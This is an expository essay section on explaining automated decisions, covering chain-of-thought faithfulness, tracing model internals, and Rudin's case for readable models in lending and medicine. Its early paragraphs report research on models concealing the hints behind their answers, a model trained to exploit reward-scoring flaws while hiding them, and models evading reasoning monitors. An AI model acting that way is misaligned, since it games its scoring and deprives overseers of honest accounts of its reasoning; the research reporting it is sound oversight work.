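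Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as chain of thought, is more likely to be the real reason because the model can use that text when producing the answer. Researchers test this by asking a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influence their answers. In some tests, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. In others, the user suggested an answer. The models often switched to the hinted option and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 of these arguments, and only one mentioned the hint.

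Those models were built before developers began training models specifically to reason at length. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the experiment on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. That is a clear improvement on one in 426, but anyone relying on the written reasoning would still have missed the hint in most cases.

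Tracing can sometimes show how a model actually reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and told it what answer a person had got by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to that answer, but the graph showed that it had worked backward from the suggested answer to find an intermediate result that would fit. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate, its written steps matched the graph, and a wrong suggestion didn't change its result.

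A model may also have learned not to mention a reason. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the software that scores models' answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the software supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. Training had also penalized it for mentioning these flaws. A feature connected with the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same texts when they removed the conversation format. When they suppressed the related features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. The researchers knew what to look for, which an outside auditor usually wouldn't.

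### When the task needs the text

Hint experiments may make a model's written reasoning look less reliable than it is, because a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning about it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and distinguishes reasoning that merely accompanies an answer from reasoning the model needs to find it. When tasks were hard enough to require written steps, models could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions for evading it.

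A log of written reasoning is useful evidence, especially when it contains something incriminating. If a lender's model writes that it is refusing someone because of her religion, an investigator should take that seriously, even though models sometimes write reasons that played no part in the decision. A log that doesn't mention religion is much weaker evidence that religion made no difference.

The value of this evidence also depends on the model and may be falling. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore not need written steps for a task that its predecessor could only do with them. If a lender replaced its model, the new logs could contain the same kind of text as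 the old ones but less of the reasoning behind the decisions.

Internals and written reasoning have nearly opposite strengths:

| Requirement | Inspection of the internals | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | the features that led to the output, when tracing works | the inputs that the model mentions, possibly without a decisive one |
| What change would have altered the outcome | known for changes to internal features; changes to the input need new runs | a suggestion at most, which needs a new run |
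| Why similar cases differ | a comparison of two traces, or a general algorithm for a small network | a comparison of two texts |
| Faithful | testable by experiment, but the account may depend on the analyst's choices | uncertain, and more likely when the task needs the text |
| Intelligible | mainly to specialists | to almost anyone |
| Usable to contest the decision | with expert help and access to the model | strong if the text admits an improper reason, weak if it doesn't |

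An investigator can combine the network's written reasoning and traces of its internals with simpler methods, such as rerunning the model with a changed input. If the written reasoning gives an applicant's new address as the reason for a refusal, she can rerun the model with an old address and see whether the refusal stands. If it does, either the address was not the reason or some other reason was enough without it, and a trace of the original run might show which.

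## Would a model with readable parameters solve the problem?

Attributions, counterfactuals and traces are all ways to compensate for the lender's choice of a model that nobody can read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision can seriously harm someone, organizations should instead use models whose parameters people can read, such as short lists of rules, points scorecards and sums of simple terms. The log would then supply most of the explanation, as it did for the scorecard.

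### The case against explaining a black box

In Rudin's main argument, which concerns faithfulness, an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation always matched the original, the lender could discard the original and use the imitation. An imperfect imitation gets some cases wrong (one in ten, if it agrees with the original 90% of the time), and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

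An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A second model could reproduce most of these predictions using race, but race would be a false explanation of them because the first model never used it. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

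This argument is strong against imitations such as LIME's weighted sum, but weaker against statements about a single decision. "With a new job, you would have got the loan" is completely true of the lender's network without being a copy of it. Rudin also objects that such counterfactuals don't help people combine a score with facts the model lacks. For example, a judge who could read the COMPAS model would see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and could allow for that.

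Rudin also argues that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules did about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A shorter form is also less likely to contain a clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

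### Many good models, some of them simple

The theoretical argument for readable models uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best. Many models often fit limited data about equally well, so this set may be large and varied. Rudin argues that a large set probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists. Roughly, some of the functions close to a complicated curve are smoother, so if all the nearby functions fit the data well, the smoother ones do too.

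Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that noise makes the set of similarly accurate models large. Two people with identical loan applications may fare differently because only one falls ill. No model can predict this from the form, and such noise makes it hard for a complicated model to do better than a simple one. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so recognizing it doesn't involve this kind of noise, and complex networks dominate on such problems.

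To guess whether the set is large, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model and seeing whether they perform about equally well. If they do, a simple model is worth looking for, although it may be hard to find. Searching for the best short rule list can take impractically long in the worst case, but specialized software found the three rules for Broward County in under a minute.

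### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of why readability matters is a medical project from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

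Another method in the study was less accurate but learned rules from the data that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

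The networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowered the risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatics. They still rejected the networks because they could not know what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might have received especially intensive care too, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

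Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and used an additive model with pairwise terms:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is its log odds. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair. Unlike a scorecard's weights, the curves can bend, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. The training program first fits the curves for single inputs, then ranks the 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for. The final model used ten pairs.

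A person can view each of the 56 terms as a graph or a heat map. The heat map for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The asthma graph shows the old pattern of lower risk for asthmatics. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it is easy, but then asthma adds nothing to the predicted risk. To redraw it, the expert needs to know how much asthma raises the risk, and the expert can't estimate that from the data because so few of the asthmatics went without intensive treatment.

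The researchers had been right to worry about other dangerous patterns. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the original study. The AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rules about either.

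Using a readable model did not greatly reduce accuracy. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but the old one had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, so it was probably about as accurate as the additive model.

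### How the additive model's log would read

An additive model with a pairwise term can reproduce the two-input lender's decisions exactly. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the terms add up directly to the output y. Half the people with a new address are refused, as are half of those with an old one, so the term for the address alone is zero. The same is true of the job. The pair term then accounts for everything:

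| Log entry | Refused (1, 0) | Approved (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Address alone | 0 | 0 |
| Job alone | 0 | 0 |
| Address and job together | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1: refuse | 0: approve |

An interaction index can produce the same numbers for the network, but someone has to choose the index and the comparison group. In the readable model, the numbers are the model's own parameters. The refused applicant can also see from the other three cells of the pair's table that a new job would have changed +0.5 to −0.5. The mix of applicants in the training data still affects how the total is divided among the terms, so the zeros for address and job depend partly on how the model was fitted.

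Real logs are longer. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms. For one patient, it predicted a 93% chance of return. The log would look roughly like this, in log odds:

| Log entry | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline, a risk of about 10% | −2.20 |
| 40 hospital stays in total | +0.31 |
| 19 stays in the last 12 months | +0.30 |
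| 10 stays in the last 6 months | +0.28 |
| 4 stays in the last 3 months | +0.21 |
| Amount of amoxicillin, an antibiotic | +0.20 |
| Amount of verapamil, a heart drug | +0.19 |
| All other terms together | +3.34 |
| Total, a risk of 93% | 2.63 |

The six largest terms account for less than a third of the rise above the baseline. The first four also overlap, because a stay last month counts toward all of them. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient. A doctor could study that many, but few patients would.

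Against the six requirements, such a log does much better than a network's:

| Requirement | What the additive model's log offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | a contribution from every input and listed pair | correlated inputs share the credit |
| What change would have altered the outcome | the answer, from the curves and tables | one change in the facts may alter several terms |
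| Why similar cases differ | the difference between two logs, term by term | the list may be long |
| Faithful | the terms are the calculation itself | nothing, if the log is correct |
| Intelligible | a graph or small table for each term | only if there are few terms and the inputs are meaningful |
| Usable to contest the decision | the whole rule, open to criticism | the evidence for the rule is elsewhere |

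The last row matters for the asthma term. The log would correctly show that asthma lowered a patient's score, but a reader would need to know about intensive care to see why acting on it was dangerous. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the terms as causes. A reader also can't tell from the parameters which uses the model is suited to. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

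### Does readability cost accuracy?

A recent credit study seems to contradict Rudin. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. This means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the network would rank about 58 more pairs correctly than logistic regression would. That difference would matter to a lender and to people who could repay but whom the weaker model ranks as risky.

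However, the readable model in this comparison was logistic regression, which can't fit nonlinear effects or interactions unless someone adds those terms by hand. The gap therefore measures how much worse a *linear* model performs. An additive model with pairwise interactions might have closed much of the gap, or none of it.

The network was also less fair than the logistic regression. Alcarva divided a disadvantaged group's rate of favorable decisions by everyone else's, where 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. Neither is good, so a model with readable parameters can still be unfair, even when it leaves out sensitive characteristics, as the logistic regression did.

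Other comparisons include better readable models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested six methods on 24 real datasets, including credit and health data. One method was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used model that adds up the effects of individual inputs and pairs of inputs.

| Method | Average AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
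|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM (additive with pairs) | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit (rules taken from trees) | 0.900 | 133 |
| Krishnamoorthy's two methods | 0.898 and 0.900 | 134 and 140 |

The EBM was as accurate as the boosted trees, and the much shorter models lost only about one point of AUC. By the rule of thumb, these datasets probably have large Rashomon sets, whereas the gap in Alcarva's study gives less reason to expect one. The EBM was readable but long, with an average of 2,278 table cells, more than XGBoost had leaves, though its cells belong to graphs that people can view one at a time.

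None of the six methods was a neural network. The link to networks is indirect, through boosted trees, which generally outperform deep networks on data arranged in tables, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that an EBM with four chosen pairs of features ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of problems that involve predicting a number.

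*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. Loan decisions involve predicting a category, so a lender would have to try several methods.

Pairwise terms also have a limit. If a lender refuses anyone with an odd number of changes out of three, no sum of single-input and pair terms can reproduce its decisions. Krishnamoorthy included an artificial dataset with two such groups of three inputs. All six methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, so the boosted trees also failed to learn the rule. The EBM performed well when two inputs mattered together but neither mattered alone. With two such pairs hidden among 100 inputs, it scored 0.956, against 0.881 for XGBoost.

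Rudin's experience with credit data is more encouraging than Alcarva's. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which teams had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well, and an additive model from Rudin's own team won a prize. Rudin proposes a legal ban on black boxes in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organizations to report how accurate readable models were. This seems easier to enforce, and it would have required Alcarva's lender to report how close the best readable model came to 0.792.

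### Images and language

A readable weight on each input would explain very little in an image classifier, because the inputs are pixels rather than columns such as income and age, which already mean something to people. Rudin proposes building a different kind of readability into the network. In one design, the network learns prototypes, which are parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. To choose a species for the bird in a new photograph, it compares the photograph with the prototypes and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

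The log of a prototype-based network could record that a bird's throat resembled a certain prototype and how much the resemblance affected the decision. This would accurately describe the last step, but ordinary deep layers still compute the similarity, and their weights are no easier to interpret than those of other deep networks. If the network matched two throats because the lighting was similar, the log might not show it.

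Readable models are even harder to use for language tasks. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but objects that the remedy is out of date where organizations already depend on language models, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, to reach the conclusion. For a benefit claim, the language model would read the documents and extract facts such as employment and income. People could inspect the network's steps, but the language model could still misread a document, and Leonelli considers the translation between the two an unsolved problem.

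Leonelli's objection is weaker for a lender whose form has thirty yes/no boxes. The lender doesn't need a language model to process those answers, even if it already uses one for letters and emails.

### What people do with visible coefficients

Rudin's case depends on the assumption that people use a model better when they can read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions.

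The two-input model was as readable as a model can be:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, including a group with no model. Those who saw these two coefficients were better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although following the predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate.

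The experiment also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1,516,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, the people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output.

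In the third experiment, 1,000 participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and visible coefficients no longer made people worse at catching its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when they had not been warned, but made no significant difference when they had.

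A loan officer who uses a readable model might therefore need warnings about unusual applicants, or might judge better by forming a view before seeing the score. The experiments are weaker evidence about auditors or applicants, because the participants were members of the public estimating prices, and nobody was contesting a decision. The researchers did benefit from the model's readability, because they could see from the $350,000 coefficient that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used this to design the apartments that misled participants.
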